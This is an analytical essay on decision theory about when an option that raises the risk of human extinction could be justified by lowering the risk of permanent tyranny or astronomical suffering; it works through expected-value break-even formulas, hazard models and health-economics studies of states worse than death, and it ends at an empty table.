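# Accepting a risk of human extinction to avoid something worse: when the trade-off can be justified

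## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Decision theory and ethics both deal with choices in which every option carries some risk of disaster. One such choice is between an option that raises the risk of human extinction and an option that raises the risk of humanity surviving in a condition so bad that extinction might have been better. Writers on the subject usually have in mind either a permanent worldwide tyranny or suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history.

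In an example with invented numbers, option A carries a 4% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of permanent worldwide tyranny, while option B carries a 1% chance of extinction and a 3% chance of tyranny. Otherwise things go well. Option A is more likely than B to end in disaster (5% against 4%) and four times as likely to kill everyone. Someone could still defend A by arguing that it cuts the chance of tyranny by two thirds and that tyranny is much worse than extinction. Whether this defence works depends on how much worse tyranny is and how far the percentages should be trusted.

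The Cold War slogan "better red than dead" was an answer to a choice roughly like this one. The economist Bryan Caplan raises another in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), where he warns that a world government founded to protect humanity from catastrophe might become totalitarian. He grants that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action, but he thinks people tend to underrate moderation and inaction. Anyone who rejects a world government because it might become totalitarian accepts whatever extra extinction risk it would have removed. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours expects some increases in global cooperation to be worth having, but it agrees with Caplan that they carry this danger and is unsure how to weigh the danger against the benefits.

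### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction means the death of all humans with no successors. The last three words matter. Suppose that people changed themselves, over many generations or by technology, until they could no longer interbreed with present-day humans. *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but nobody need have lost anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this point in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), and for that reason he uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life in general. (He also considers whether a new intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans had died out. He thinks this far from certain, and adds that such a species might lack the qualities that people have reason to value.)

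Existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defines it as an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, likewise treats it as the loss of humanity's potential and lists three forms: extinction, a permanent collapse of civilization, and a permanent dystopia.

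These definitions depend mainly on whether the harm is permanent. Bostrom says a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be a horrible but "endurable" disaster, because humanity could eventually recover. Ord, in a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, judges a regime by what remains possible after it ends. It was a dark age if all of humanity's chances are still open, but an existential catastrophe if a fall into extinction or collapse has become much more likely than a recovery, even if the regime did not last for millions of years.

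Extinction and permanent tyranny therefore both count as existential catastrophes, and advice to reduce existential risk does not by itself settle a choice between them. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Maxipok favours option B, since 4% is less than 5%. That is sensible if the two disasters are about equally bad, and they nearly are when measured by lost potential, because the good future is gone either way. But maxipok leaves out how people's lives would go under the tyranny, which is the basis of the case for option A.

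### Two candidates for the worse outcome

Caplan describes the original aim of totalitarian rulers as remaking human beings, so that ordinary people with selfish concerns become willing servants. He traces the usual features of totalitarian government to that aim: an all-embracing ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, and control of the media, the army and the economy. Such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century.

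The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, but Caplan thinks they could have. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but under their successors, senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can shut out the rest of the world to prevent this, but then it stagnates and its neighbours overtake it. A regime that covered the whole world would have no neighbours, so it could stagnate safely, and its officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible.

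Stable totalitarianism is a worldwide totalitarian regime that lasts for centuries or longer, with little hope of recovery. Caplan bases his picture of it on Orwell's *1984*, where the Thought Police watch people through two-way television sets and Winston Smith can keep a secret diary only because his set is in an unusual position. Unlike the regime in the novel, the stable version has no rival states to flee to and uses brain scans to find closet sceptics before they can rise in the party.

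The other candidate is an s-risk (the "s" stands for suffering), a risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. The definition comes from *S-risks* (2017), a talk published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing such outcomes. The talk uses an example from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which an operator wants Greta, a human mind running on a small computer, to manage her owner's house. When she refuses, he speeds up her time so that she lives through months of solitary confinement while only a few seconds pass for him. The suffering would reach the scale of an s-risk only if an enormous number of such minds were treated the same way.

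The operator wants the house to run and has no wish to hurt Greta for its own sake. The *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, from the same research group, distinguishes three kinds of suffering: suffering that arises as a by-product of some large project, suffering that someone inflicts on purpose, and suffering that occurs in nature without anyone causing it. Its precedent for the first kind is factory farming. Meat producers killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020.

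The two candidates differ in the number of lives involved. Eight billion people under a world regime for a thousand years would live about 8 × 10¹² person-years. S-risks usually presuppose a civilization that has spread into space, and Bostrom gives 10³⁴ as a lower bound for the years of human life that the accessible universe could support. If one in a billion of those years consisted of severe suffering, the total would be 10²⁵ person-years, about a trillion times as many as under the regime. The candidates also differ in duration, which calendar time can measure poorly, since a few seconds for the operator were months for Greta.

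They also differ in how bad each life is. An s-risk involves severe suffering by definition, while life under totalitarianism varies a great deal. Under the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, which had the highest death rate per head of any totalitarian regime, 75% of the population was still alive after three years, as Caplan notes, but the survivors lived in terror. He also allows that drugs or genetic engineering might one day make a population docile enough to control without much brutality, as in Huxley's *Brave New World*. It is far from obvious that a life in Huxley's world is worse than no life at all. Caplan himself suggests only that an eternity of totalitarianism would "perhaps" be worse than extinction.

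As the 2017 talk defines it, an s-risk does not have to be worse than extinction either. The definition depends only on how much suffering the future contains, not on what else it contains. The speaker imagines a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, and people disagree about whether the happiness could outweigh the suffering. But 80,000 Hours notes that people who talk about s-risks often mean only outcomes that are worse than extinction.

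### Probability, utility and expected value

The probability of human extinction has to mean a degree of belief, which is how confident a reasonable person would be given the evidence available now. Nobody can work it out by counting how often extinction has happened. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that is empty but that, as far as you can tell, might contain a hungry lion. The cave is unsafe for you in the sense that matters for your decision. The first atomic test was risky in the same sense, because some people feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, which physicists now know to be impossible.

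Caplan argues that explicit numbers make disagreements clearer, even though attaching a number to a degree of belief can look like false precision. Someone who puts one risk at 2% and another at 0.1% shows listeners which worries her more, whereas they would have to guess if she called both "serious".

Utility is a number that measures how good or bad an outcome is. It can reflect one person's preferences or how good the outcome is morally, and a choice that affects all of humanity calls mainly for the moral measure. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

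The usual classroom example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. Suppose a dry walk with free hands is worth 10, a soaking is worth 0, and a walk with the umbrella is worth 8 whatever the weather. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so taking it is better. If the chance of rain is 10%, leaving it at home has an expected value of 9, so leaving it is better. At 20%, the two options have equal expected value.

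The word "expected" is slightly misleading, because 7 is an average over the possibilities and no single walk without the umbrella is ever worth that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two kinds of argument for choosing by expected value. The first is that a person who follows it tends to do better over many walks. This is of little help with extinction, because nobody would be left to make later choices. The second kind doesn't depend on repetition. It starts from conditions that consistent preferences should satisfy, and shows that anyone who meets them chooses as if maximizing expected utility. Some philosophers reject those conditions, so expected value has rivals, and this report uses it as a starting point.

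### Why extinction has the value 0

A utility scale, like a temperature scale, needs a chosen zero and unit. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the Celsius scale puts 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point. Water at 0 °C still contains heat, and likewise, an outcome with a utility of 0 can still be good or bad. Extinction is a convenient zero when the question is whether some other outcome is better or worse than extinction.

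Suppose that good survival, meaning all the futures that avoid both disasters, has an average value of 10, extinction has a value of 0, and permanent tyranny has a value of −20. Option A then has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.3, and option B has 0.96 × 10 − 0.03 × 20 = 9.0, so A's is higher by 0.3.

If we move the zero to good survival and keep the distances the same, extinction becomes −10 and tyranny −30. A scores −0.7 and B scores −1.0, so A is still ahead by 0.3. On both scales, extinction is 10 worse than good survival, and each percentage point of probability moved from good survival to extinction lowers the score by 0.1, so assigning extinction a value of 0 implies nothing about whether it matters.

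Changing only the value of tyranny, however, alters the gap between it and the other outcomes. If tyranny has a value of −2 instead of −20, A scores 9.48 and B scores 9.54, so B is the better option.

The 0 is also a simplification, because it has to cover everything about the extinction outcome, including the deaths of the people now alive and the lives of any animals that remain. Strictly, a nuclear war that killed everyone and a gradual, painless dying out would need different numbers.

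### Accepting a risk of extinction and seeking extinction

A person who picks option A does not want humanity to die out. Given a third option with A's low chance of tyranny and B's low chance of extinction, she would take it at once, because she accepts A's extra extinction risk only to make tyranny less likely. Someone who seeks extinction would see no benefit in the third option's lower extinction risk.

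Seeking extinction for its own sake requires a different set of values, on which even good survival falls below 0. The review of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* discusses one possible basis for such values, the procreation asymmetry, according to which it is bad to create people whose lives are not worth living but not good to create people whose lives are. Since any long future will contain some people whose lives are not worth living, a defender of the asymmetry could argue that a peaceful extinction would be good. The case for option A requires only the much weaker claim that extinction is better than the particular outcome that A makes less likely.

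The distinction is less clear in one case. Suppose good survival is still worth 10, but the worse outcome is worth −50 and has a 30% chance of happening if humanity survives. Survival then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, which is lower than the value of extinction, so by expected value even someone who loves the good future should prefer certain extinction to the gamble. She would still drop that preference as soon as someone found a way to make the worse outcome unlikely enough. The example also shows that the conclusion can depend on a single estimated probability.

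A choice like the one between A and B is easiest to handle in steps. The first is to set up the comparison and find the break-even condition, where the added extinction risk cancels the benefit. The next steps are to estimate the outcomes' values, estimate their probabilities, and test how much the answer changes if those estimates are wrong. The last steps are to choose a decision rule, since expected value is not the only candidate, and to ask who, if anyone, may impose such a risk on everyone else.

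## How much extinction risk a reduction in the worse outcome is worth

Switching from option B to option A raises the chance of extinction from 1% to 4% and lowers the chance of tyranny from 3% to 1%. The added extinction risk, ε, is therefore 3 percentage points, and the averted risk of tyranny, δ, is 2 points. The average value of good survival is g and the value of the worse outcome is −w, with extinction still at 0. In the earlier example, g was 10 and w was 20.

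### The break-even condition

The chances of the three outcomes must add up to 100%. So if extinction becomes ε more likely and the worse outcome becomes δ less likely, the chance of good survival changes by δ − ε. (From B to A it falls by one point, from 96% to 95%.) Good survival therefore adds (δ − ε)g to the change in expected value, the lower chance of the worse outcome adds δw, and extinction adds nothing because its value is 0. The total change is

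δ(g + w) − εg.

For A and B this comes to 0.02 × 30 − 0.03 × 10 = 0.3, which equals the difference found by scoring the two options separately.

The risky option is better whenever this total is positive. As long as g is positive, we can divide by it and get the break-even condition:

ε < δ(1 + r), where r = w/g.

The badness ratio, r, is how far the worse outcome lies below extinction divided by how far good survival lies above it. In the example r is 20/10 = 2, so A is worth choosing if it adds less than 2 × (1 + r) = 6 points of extinction risk, and it adds three. If tyranny has a value of −2, as in the earlier case where B was better, r is 0.2 and the limit is only 2.4 points. The two options are equally good at r = 0.5, where tyranny has a value of −5.

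If someone thinks that tyranny is exactly as far below extinction as good survival is above it (r = 1), then by expected value she should accept up to two points of extinction risk for each point of tyranny risk averted. Moving a point of probability from tyranny (−10) to good survival (+10) gains twice as much expected value as moving a point from good survival to extinction (0) loses. The 1 in the formula is easy to forget, and without it she would trade the two risks one for one.

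The condition doesn't depend on the original levels of risk. Raising the chance of extinction from 1% to 4% is as bad as raising it from 30% to 33%. This makes estimation a little easier, because someone who has no idea how likely extinction is overall may still have a view on how much a particular treaty or weapon would change it.

The table shows how the limit grows with r when the risky option averts one percentage point of the worse outcome.

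| Badness ratio r | Value of the worse outcome, if good survival is worth 10 | Added extinction risk at which the options tie (δ = 1 point) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 point |
| 1 | −10 | 2 points |
| 9 | −90 | 10 points |
| 99 | −990 | 100 points |

In the top row the worse outcome is exactly as bad as extinction, so only the total chance of disaster matters, as under Bostrom's maxipok rule.

The limit in the bottom row can't be reached, because no option can add 100 points to a risk that is already above zero. At r = 99, every possible increase in extinction risk therefore passes the test, including an increase to certainty. As in the earlier example, where survival had an expected value of −8, this happens because the expected value is negative, but here a 1% chance of the worse outcome is enough to make it so. With a 5% chance of extinction and a 94% chance of good survival, the expected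 value is 0.94 × 10 − 0.01 × 990 = −0.5. Someone who gets this result might reasonably recheck her numbers or reconsider the rule.

### Outcomes that are bad but better than extinction

The derivation does not require w to be positive. If tyranny is bad but still better than extinction, its value is between 0 and g, so w is negative and r is between −1 and 0. For example, if tyranny has a value of 5 and good survival has a value of 10, then r is −0.5, and averting one point of tyranny risk is worth up to half a point of added extinction risk. At r = −1, tyranny would be as good as good survival, so averting it would be worth no added extinction risk.

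So it isn't enough, as an objection to option A, to say that life under tyranny would be better than no life. That makes the acceptable extinction risk smaller than the averted risk, but the acceptable risk stays above zero as long as tyranny is worse than good survival. (Option A itself would fail, since it adds more extinction risk than it averts tyranny.)

Duration has a large effect on r, which is why the argument needs a stable tyranny. Suppose humanity has 99 centuries ahead of it, each worth 1 if things go well. A world regime takes over for one century, worth −5, then falls, and the other 98 centuries go well. That future is worth 93, compared with 99 without the regime, so r is −93/99, or about −0.94. Averting one point of this risk is worth only about 0.06 points of extinction risk, even though the century under the regime is five times as bad as an ordinary century is good.

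The usual long-run argument for prioritizing the prevention of extinction depends on the same fact about duration. Alexandrie and Eden point out in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that the argument assumes extinction lowers welfare permanently and other catastrophes do not. If another catastrophe also had permanent effects, as a tyranny that could not end would, the argument would no longer single out extinction.

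### Where the added extinction risk comes from

The same rise in the chance of extinction can make expected value better or worse, depending on which outcome extinction replaces. For example, a doomsday weapon that goes off only if a world regime has permanently taken power would turn some futures of tyranny into extinction and leave every other future unchanged. Then ε equals δ, the chance of good survival does not change, and the total change in expected value simplifies to δw, which is positive if tyranny is even slightly worse than extinction.

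Now suppose the weapon never stops a tyranny but sometimes goes off by accident. All of the added extinction risk then comes out of the probability of good survival, so δ is 0 and the change is −εg, a pure loss.

Most real proposals would draw their added extinction risk partly from good survival and partly from tyranny. Option A raises the chance of extinction by three points, with a net one point coming from good survival and two from tyranny. A is therefore better when 2w exceeds g, which means when r is above 0.5. If A had still averted two points of tyranny but taken three points from good survival, the chance of extinction would have risen by five points and r would have had to exceed 1.5. The defender of a risky option therefore has to estimate how much it would lower the chance of good survival, because the total added extinction risk doesn't show this.

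The condition also treats g and w as fixed, but a risky option could change them. Suppose A involves a military confrontation that leaves the survivors in a somewhat worse world even when it succeeds. If this lowers the average value of good survival from 10 to 9.5, A's expected value is 0.95 × 9.5 − 0.01 × 20 = 8.825, which is lower than B's 9.0. A fall in g of just over 3% is enough to cancel A's lead, because it applies in the 95% of cases where nothing disastrous happens.

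Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, gives a model that helps to find such effects. For each period, he multiplies the probability that humanity survives to it, the expected number of beings alive in it and the average value of their lives. He then adds up the results to get the value of the future. Extinction reduces the probability of reaching later periods to zero. A permanent totalitarian regime could leave that probability high but make the average value of a life low or negative. Failing to settle space would keep the number of lives small. An option could harm the future in any of these ways without the harm showing up in ε.

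The number of lives could matter a lot. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that if welfare adds up across all lives, nearly all of the expected value or disvalue of humanity's future comes from scenarios in which humans or their descendants colonize space. On that view, a minority of futures with enormous populations could largely determine the average, g, and an option that made space settlement less likely could do more damage than its effect on extinction suggests.

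### When survival has zero or negative value

Dividing by g works only if g is positive. If g is 0, good survival is worth no more than extinction, and r is undefined. The undivided formula still gives δw, so any amount of extinction risk is acceptable in return for any reduction in an outcome worse than extinction.

If g is negative, the break-even condition gives wrong answers, because dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality. Suppose that "good" survival is worth −2 and tyranny is worth −20. The badness ratio is then −10, and the condition would require A to add fewer than −18 points of extinction risk, so A fails it. But A is better, with an expected value of −2.1 against B's −2.52. When g is negative, the added extinction risk is itself a benefit, as it is for anyone who seeks extinction for its own sake, so there is no trade-off to justify.

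Both sides of the usual argument therefore have to assume a sign for g, and writers disagree about which sign is right. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen asks whether humanity's continued existence is morally desirable at all, partly because of how people treat animals. The Sentience Institute points out that prioritizing extinction risk assumes that survival and expansion into space have a highly positive expected value.

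### Two hazards over time

So far each option has been a single gamble that settles everything at once, but real risks continue over time. If humanity avoids extinction this century, it could still fall into tyranny in the next, which extinction would have prevented. Lowering only the risk of extinction can therefore raise the eventual chance of the worse outcome, even if it doesn't make that outcome more likely in any given year.

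According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *S-risk* page, Pete Rowlett posted a model for studying this effect on the forum, a discussion site, on 10 May 2023. In each period, humanity faces a 20c chance of extinction and a c chance of astronomical suffering, where c is a small number. If neither happens, humanity faces the same chances in the next period. Neither disaster can be undone. Rowlett stresses that the numbers are made up.

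The model becomes easy to solve if the worse outcome counts as a single loss, w, measured in good periods. (A w of 500 means that it would take 500 good periods to make up for it.) Some disaster happens with probability 21c per period, so good survival lasts 1/(21c) periods on average, counting the period in which it ends. One disaster in 21 is the worse outcome. The total expected value is

1/(21c) − w/21 = (1 − cw)/(21c).

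Now suppose someone permanently halves the extinction hazard to 10c. Good survival lasts longer, 1/(11c) periods on average. The chance of the worse outcome in each period has not changed, but its eventual chance rises from 1/21 to 1/11, or from about 4.8% to 9.1%. The total becomes (1 − cw)/(11c).

Halving the extinction hazard changes only the denominator, so whether it does good depends on the sign of 1 − cw. The total nearly doubles in size, which is an improvement if cw is below 1, because the total was positive, and a loss if cw is above 1, because it was negative. Each extra period of survival brings one good period and a chance c of losing w, so it is worth having only if the good period is worth more than cw.

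The same calculation applies in reverse to someone who lets the extinction hazard rise from 10c to 20c so that the worse outcome has less time to happen. She lowers the chance that it ever happens by about 4.3 percentage points and gives up roughly 0.043/c good periods. She gains overall only if cw is greater than 1.

Suppose someone instead halves the chance of the worse outcome to c/2 per period and leaves extinction at 20c. The total becomes (1 − cw/2)/(20.5c). For any positive w, this is better than leaving both hazards alone. It is also better than halving the extinction hazard if cw is above 9.5/15, or about 0.63, which is the solution to 11(1 − cw/2) = 20.5(1 − cw), where the two totals are equal.

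With c at 0.1% per period, and extinction therefore at 2%, the totals are as follows.

| Loss w, in good periods | Both hazards left alone | Extinction hazard halved | Worse outcome's hazard halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6 | 90.9 | 48.8 |
| 500 | 23.8 | 45.5 | 36.6 |
| 633 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 33.3 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 24.4 |
| 2,000 | −47.6 | −90.9 | 0 |

Between 633 and 1,000, reducing extinction risk still does good, but less good than halving the other hazard does. It does harm only above 1,000. A person could therefore agree that s-risks deserve priority without thinking that reducing extinction risk is harmful.

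Rowlett draws the stronger conclusion that s-risks outweigh extinction risks in the expected value calculation, so work on extinction alone does not address the main problem. He assumes that a period of astronomical suffering is much worse than a good period is good. In the single-loss version, this assumption is not enough to support his conclusion. With c at 0.1%, for example, a loss of 100 good periods is only a tenth of the loss that would make longer survival harmful.

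The duration of the suffering makes the difference. In Rowlett's model, the loss recurs in every remaining period because the suffering never stops, while good survival can end at any time. Over 10,000 periods, suffering only as bad per period as ordinary life is good would be a loss equal to nearly 10,000 good periods, about ten times the break-even figure. Rowlett's conclusion is reasonable given this assumption, though he presents the model as rough and leaves a proof that the suffering term dominates for later work.

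Suppose instead that the bad state can also end in extinction, with the same 20c chance per period. It then lasts 1/(20c) periods on average. If each of those periods is s times as bad as a good period is good, w equals s/(20c) and cw equals s/20, so halving the good state's extinction hazard does harm only if s exceeds 20. If the same work also halves the chance that the bad state ends in extinction, the threshold falls to about 6.5, because the work then prolongs the bad state as well as the good one. A shelter that would protect a tyrannical government as well as anyone else could have this effect.

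### How long the change lasts

Treating the halving above as permanent is a strong assumption. According to *High risk, low reward*, a summary of work by the philosopher Thorstad, it is very unlikely that anything people could do today would keep the risk extremely low for millions of years. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* lists limitations of an earlier framework by Ord, including that it does not explicitly address how long a reduction lasts.

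If the extinction hazard is halved for one period only, 10c of probability moves from extinction to carrying on, and carrying on is worth (1 − cw)/(21c). The c cancels, and the gain is 10(1 − cw)/21, a little under half a good period even when w is zero. Sittler finds much the same with extinction as the only hazard. If the risk per century is constant, halving it for one century adds half a century to humanity's expected future, whether the risk started high or low. (A high risk leaves more to remove, but it also means that less future is at stake.)

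The temporary version still breaks even between doing good and doing harm at cw = 1. But halving the worse outcome's hazard becomes the better option at cw = 0.475 instead of 0.63. With c at 0.1%, that is a loss of 475 good periods instead of 633. The threshold falls because the benefit of a permanent cut in extinction risk builds up over the whole future, and a temporary cut loses most of that advantage.

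Later hazards could also be much lower than present ones. In one of Sittler's examples, the risk of extinction is 10% per century for a thousand years and 0.1% afterwards. Halving this century's risk then adds 19.5 centuries to the expected future, compared with half a century if the risk stayed at 10%. If the hazard of the worse outcome fell in the same way, most of the extra time would come after both dangers had shrunk, and w would have to be far larger to make that time undesirable. If the worse outcome became more likely later on, the extra time would be worth less, and could be harmful.

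For someone deciding on a single gamble today, the g in the break-even condition should therefore be the value of carrying on with the hazards still in place. She will usually count "nothing terrible happened" as good survival, but the hazards continue afterwards. With c at 0.1% and w at 500, the average future contains 47.6 good periods, but carrying on is worth only 23.8 after accounting for the later chance of the worse outcome. Using the lower value doubles r from about 10.5 to 21 and nearly doubles the extinction risk worth accepting. When cw is above 1, carrying on has a negative value, so extinction needs no compensating benefit, as described above.

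### Checking for a third option

The break-even condition compares only two options, so A can beat B without being a good choice. The third option described earlier, with B's chance of extinction and A's chance of tyranny (1% each), beats both as long as good survival is better than either disaster. This is true whatever the value of r, which is a good reason to look for such an option before arguing about how bad tyranny is.

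Regulators face the same problem on a smaller scale. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, discusses measures that reduce one risk but increase another, as medical treatments with side effects do. By 1997, passenger-side airbags in American cars had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but save fewer adults, while a "smart" airbag could improve on both figures. Wiener pictures the best available trade-offs as a frontier. With a given technology and budget, a society at the frontier can get more protection against one risk only by giving up protection against the other, but an innovation can push the whole frontier outwards, which he calls a "risk-superior" move.

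Rowlett suggests that stronger institutions might reduce both extinction risk and s-risks, since they could make nuclear war less likely and strengthen respect for human rights. We need to check whether each institution would do so, and Caplan's warning about world government applies to the more ambitious ones.

A third option can beat both A and B without matching the lower figure on either risk. For example, an option with a 2% chance of extinction and a 1.5% chance of tyranny scores 0.965 × 10 − 0.015 × 20 = 9.35 with the original values, compared with 9.3 for A and 9.0 for B. Applying the break-even condition to each pair shows that this compromise is the best of the three for any r between −1/3 and 3. A is therefore the best choice only if r is above 3, whereas an r above 0.5 was enough when B was the only alternative.

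Wiener says institutions overlook such options because different bodies are responsible for different risks, some dangers attract more attention than others, vocal interest groups distort decisions, and studying side effects takes time and money. A group that exists to prevent tyranny may well treat the extinction risk it creates as somebody else's problem, and a group that exists to prevent extinction can do the same with the risk of tyranny. He rejects both "do no harm" and "ignore side effects" as rules, and recommends weighing the downsides of further deliberation against the harm from the errors it would prevent.

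In a choice like the one between A and B, the main drawback of deliberating is the risk that builds up in the meantime. If B's 3% chance of tyranny is spread evenly over a century, spending a year looking for a better option means facing about 0.03 percentage points of that risk. If nearly all of the danger falls within the next few months, there may be no time to look.

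## Whether an outcome can be worse than extinction, and by how much

The badness ratio, r, has so far been an invented number. Health economists face a smaller version of the problem of finding a real value, because some states of health seem worse than death. By convention, they give full health the value 1 and being dead the value 0, so states worse than being dead need negative values (*Drop Dead*, Office of Health Economics, 2020).

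### The standard gamble

One way to find these values is the standard gamble. For a state better than death, the respondent chooses between living in that state for certain and a gamble that brings full health with probability p and immediate death otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the respondent has no preference. If p is then 0.7, the state has a value of 0.7, because that is the expected value of the gamble. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* used this method to value life with seizures from a brain tumour.

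For a state worse than death, the respondent chooses between certain death and a gamble between full health and the bad state. In *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D*, a study of a health questionnaire, interviewers put this choice to people who thought that a very bad state, the "pits", was worse than death. If a respondent is indifferent when the chance of full health is p, and the bad state has the value v, then

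0 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × v, so v = −p/(1 − p).

We can put the same question about humanity. Suppose someone is indifferent between certain extinction and a gamble that leads to good survival with probability p and to the worse outcome with probability 1 − p. Then pg − (1 − p)w = 0, and

r = w/g = p/(1 − p).

A person who would need a 90% chance of good survival has an r of 9, and a person who would need 99% has an r of 99. In the earlier table, these ratios gave limits of 10 and 100 points of added extinction risk. Few people could say with any confidence which ratio is theirs.

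The difficulty grows as p approaches 1. Increasing p from 0.50 to 0.51 raises r by 0.04, from 0.90 to 0.91 by about 1.1, and from 0.98 to 0.99 by 50.

An answer of 0.99 corresponds to an r of 99, which, as noted earlier, implies that even certain extinction can be the better option. Someone who can't accept that implication should lower her p.

Her answer may also reflect caution. The formula assumes that she maximizes expected value, and if she dislikes gambling with terrible outcomes she will ask for a higher p than her opinion of the outcome would justify, so the formula will give an r that is too high. (If she then uses a decision rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, she counts her caution twice.)

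### What people answer about states worse than death

Another method, the time trade-off, uses years instead of probabilities. In *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, respondents who thought a state was worse than being dead compared immediate death with 10 − x years in that state followed by x years in full health. If they found the two options equally good, the state's value is −x/(10 − x). A value of −3 therefore means that it takes three years in full health to offset each year in the state.

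The Canadian researchers measured answers in three-month steps, so the lowest possible value was −39, for someone who would need nine and three-quarter good years to make up for three bad months. One step earlier, with nine and a half good years and six bad months, the value is −19. A respondent unsure which of these two answers to give is therefore choosing between values that differ by a factor of about two.

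Extreme answers also distort averages. If nine people give a state −1 and a tenth gives it −39, the mean is −4.8, which is far worse than nine of the ten think it is. Many researchers compress the negative values. The Canadian team rescaled theirs so that none fell below −0.975, and the SF-6D team used −p instead of −p/(1 − p). On both scales, an r of 9 would become −0.90 and an r of 99 would become −0.99. Published values of this kind can't be used for r, because they would put it below 1 for every outcome, however bad.

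*Time to tweak the TTO* also explains that positive and negative values may not lie on one scale, because interviewers use different procedures for states better and worse than being dead. That matters for r, which divides a negative value by a positive one. Giving up one more year always lowers a positive value by 0.1 in the ten-year version, but going from eight to nine years on the negative side lowers the value from −4 to −9.

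People also disagree about whether a state is worse than death. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022), in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*, analysed answers from 983 members of the Dutch public, who each valued ten health states, including one with extreme problems in all five areas the questionnaire covers. Of these respondents, 382 rated none of the ten as worse than being dead. Two gave every state the lowest possible value, −1, even a very mild one, so it is doubtful that they understood the task.

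When Roudijk and colleagues followed each respondent separately, they found that values fell as health states became more severe, and fell faster below zero, the value of being dead, than above it. Earlier studies had found that the average negative value hardly changed with severity, as if people could not tell how bad a state was once they rated it below zero. Roudijk and colleagues think this is a selection effect. As states get worse, more people begin to rate them as worse than being dead, and these people give values just below zero, which keeps the average up.

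Negative answers, which rate a health state as worse than being dead, carry some information, but they depend on the method. *Dealing with the health state 'dead' when using discrete choice experiments* found that 49% of participants rated at least one state as worse than being dead when they chose between pairs of states, and 54% did so in a version of the time trade-off. In the time trade-off, one state got a mean value of −0.4, while a plainly more severe one got a higher value, about −0.15.

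Some answers imply that a state has a value of minus infinity. In *The use of composite time trade-off and discrete choice experiment methods*, people thought aloud while they valued states of mental well-being. One participant, who had experienced mental illness herself, would not accept the worst state no matter how many good years came before it.

The kind of harm matters too. In *Measuring Preferences for Health States Worse than Death*, Patrick, Starks and colleagues (1994) interviewed healthy adults and nursing home residents. Most rated severe constant pain as better than death, but they more often rated dementia and coma as equal to or worse than death. If people judged political outcomes the same way, some might consider a regime that drugged its subjects into docility worse than a brutal one.

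But a person's preference for death over life with dementia does not imply that everyone else should die too. She gambles only with her own life, and other people go on living if she loses it. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and researchers cannot interview those people about their preferences.

### Surveys about extinction and the future

Surveys that ask people to compare extinction with a dystopia seem to be rare. The closest may be an informal one by the blogger Scott Alexander, who reported the answers of 1,090 readers in *Survey Results* (2016). He asked how sure of going to Heaven they would need to be to prefer a world with both Heaven and Hell to one where death is the end. This is a standard gamble in which oblivion has a value of zero. About 320 readers required certainty, which implies an infinite r, while 69 would have accepted certain damnation,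 which implies they thought Hell no worse than oblivion. The rest were spread between these extremes.

The respondents were self-selected, and Alexander had asked them to choose selfishly, so their answers don't show what they would choose for humanity. They also had different Hells in mind. One reader commented that some depictions of Hell sounded fairly entertaining, and that he would accept odds of 60 to 40 for those (an r of 1.5) but would need near certainty for others. Another question asked respondents to choose between a million happy people and 100 trillion trillion miserable ones who did not quite wish they had never been born. Answers to the different questions correlated only weakly, so most respondents did not seem to be weighing suffering against oblivion at one fixed rate.

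There is more careful research on how bad extinction is compared with a good future. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment by Schubert, Caviola and Faber in which participants judged which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, or the one between that catastrophe and extinction. When the researchers told them that the survivors of the 80% catastrophe would go on to build a utopia, more than three quarters chose the second difference. This result is relevant to g because it suggests that people think extinction is worse when the future it prevents is better, but it does not provide an estimate of w.

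*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, a later set of five studies, found that 2,147 people in the United States and China tended to regard preventing extinction as a priority for society. Someone can believe that and still think a few outcomes would be worse.

### What moral theories imply for r

Surveys can show at most what people think r is. Moral theories give reasons for different values of r, and an invented case shows how far apart those values are.

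Suppose good survival and a tyranny would each last 1,000 years with a constant population, and extinction would be immediate and painless. In good survival, a typical year of life contains 1.1 units of happiness and 0.1 of suffering, a net value of 1. Under the tyranny, it contains 0.5 of happiness and 1 of suffering, a net value of −0.5. People now alive have 40 years left on average, and future people live for 80 years. The totals in the table are per person now alive, so each person accounts for 40 years of their own life and twelve future lives.

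| How the view counts lives | g | w | r |
|---|---|---|---|
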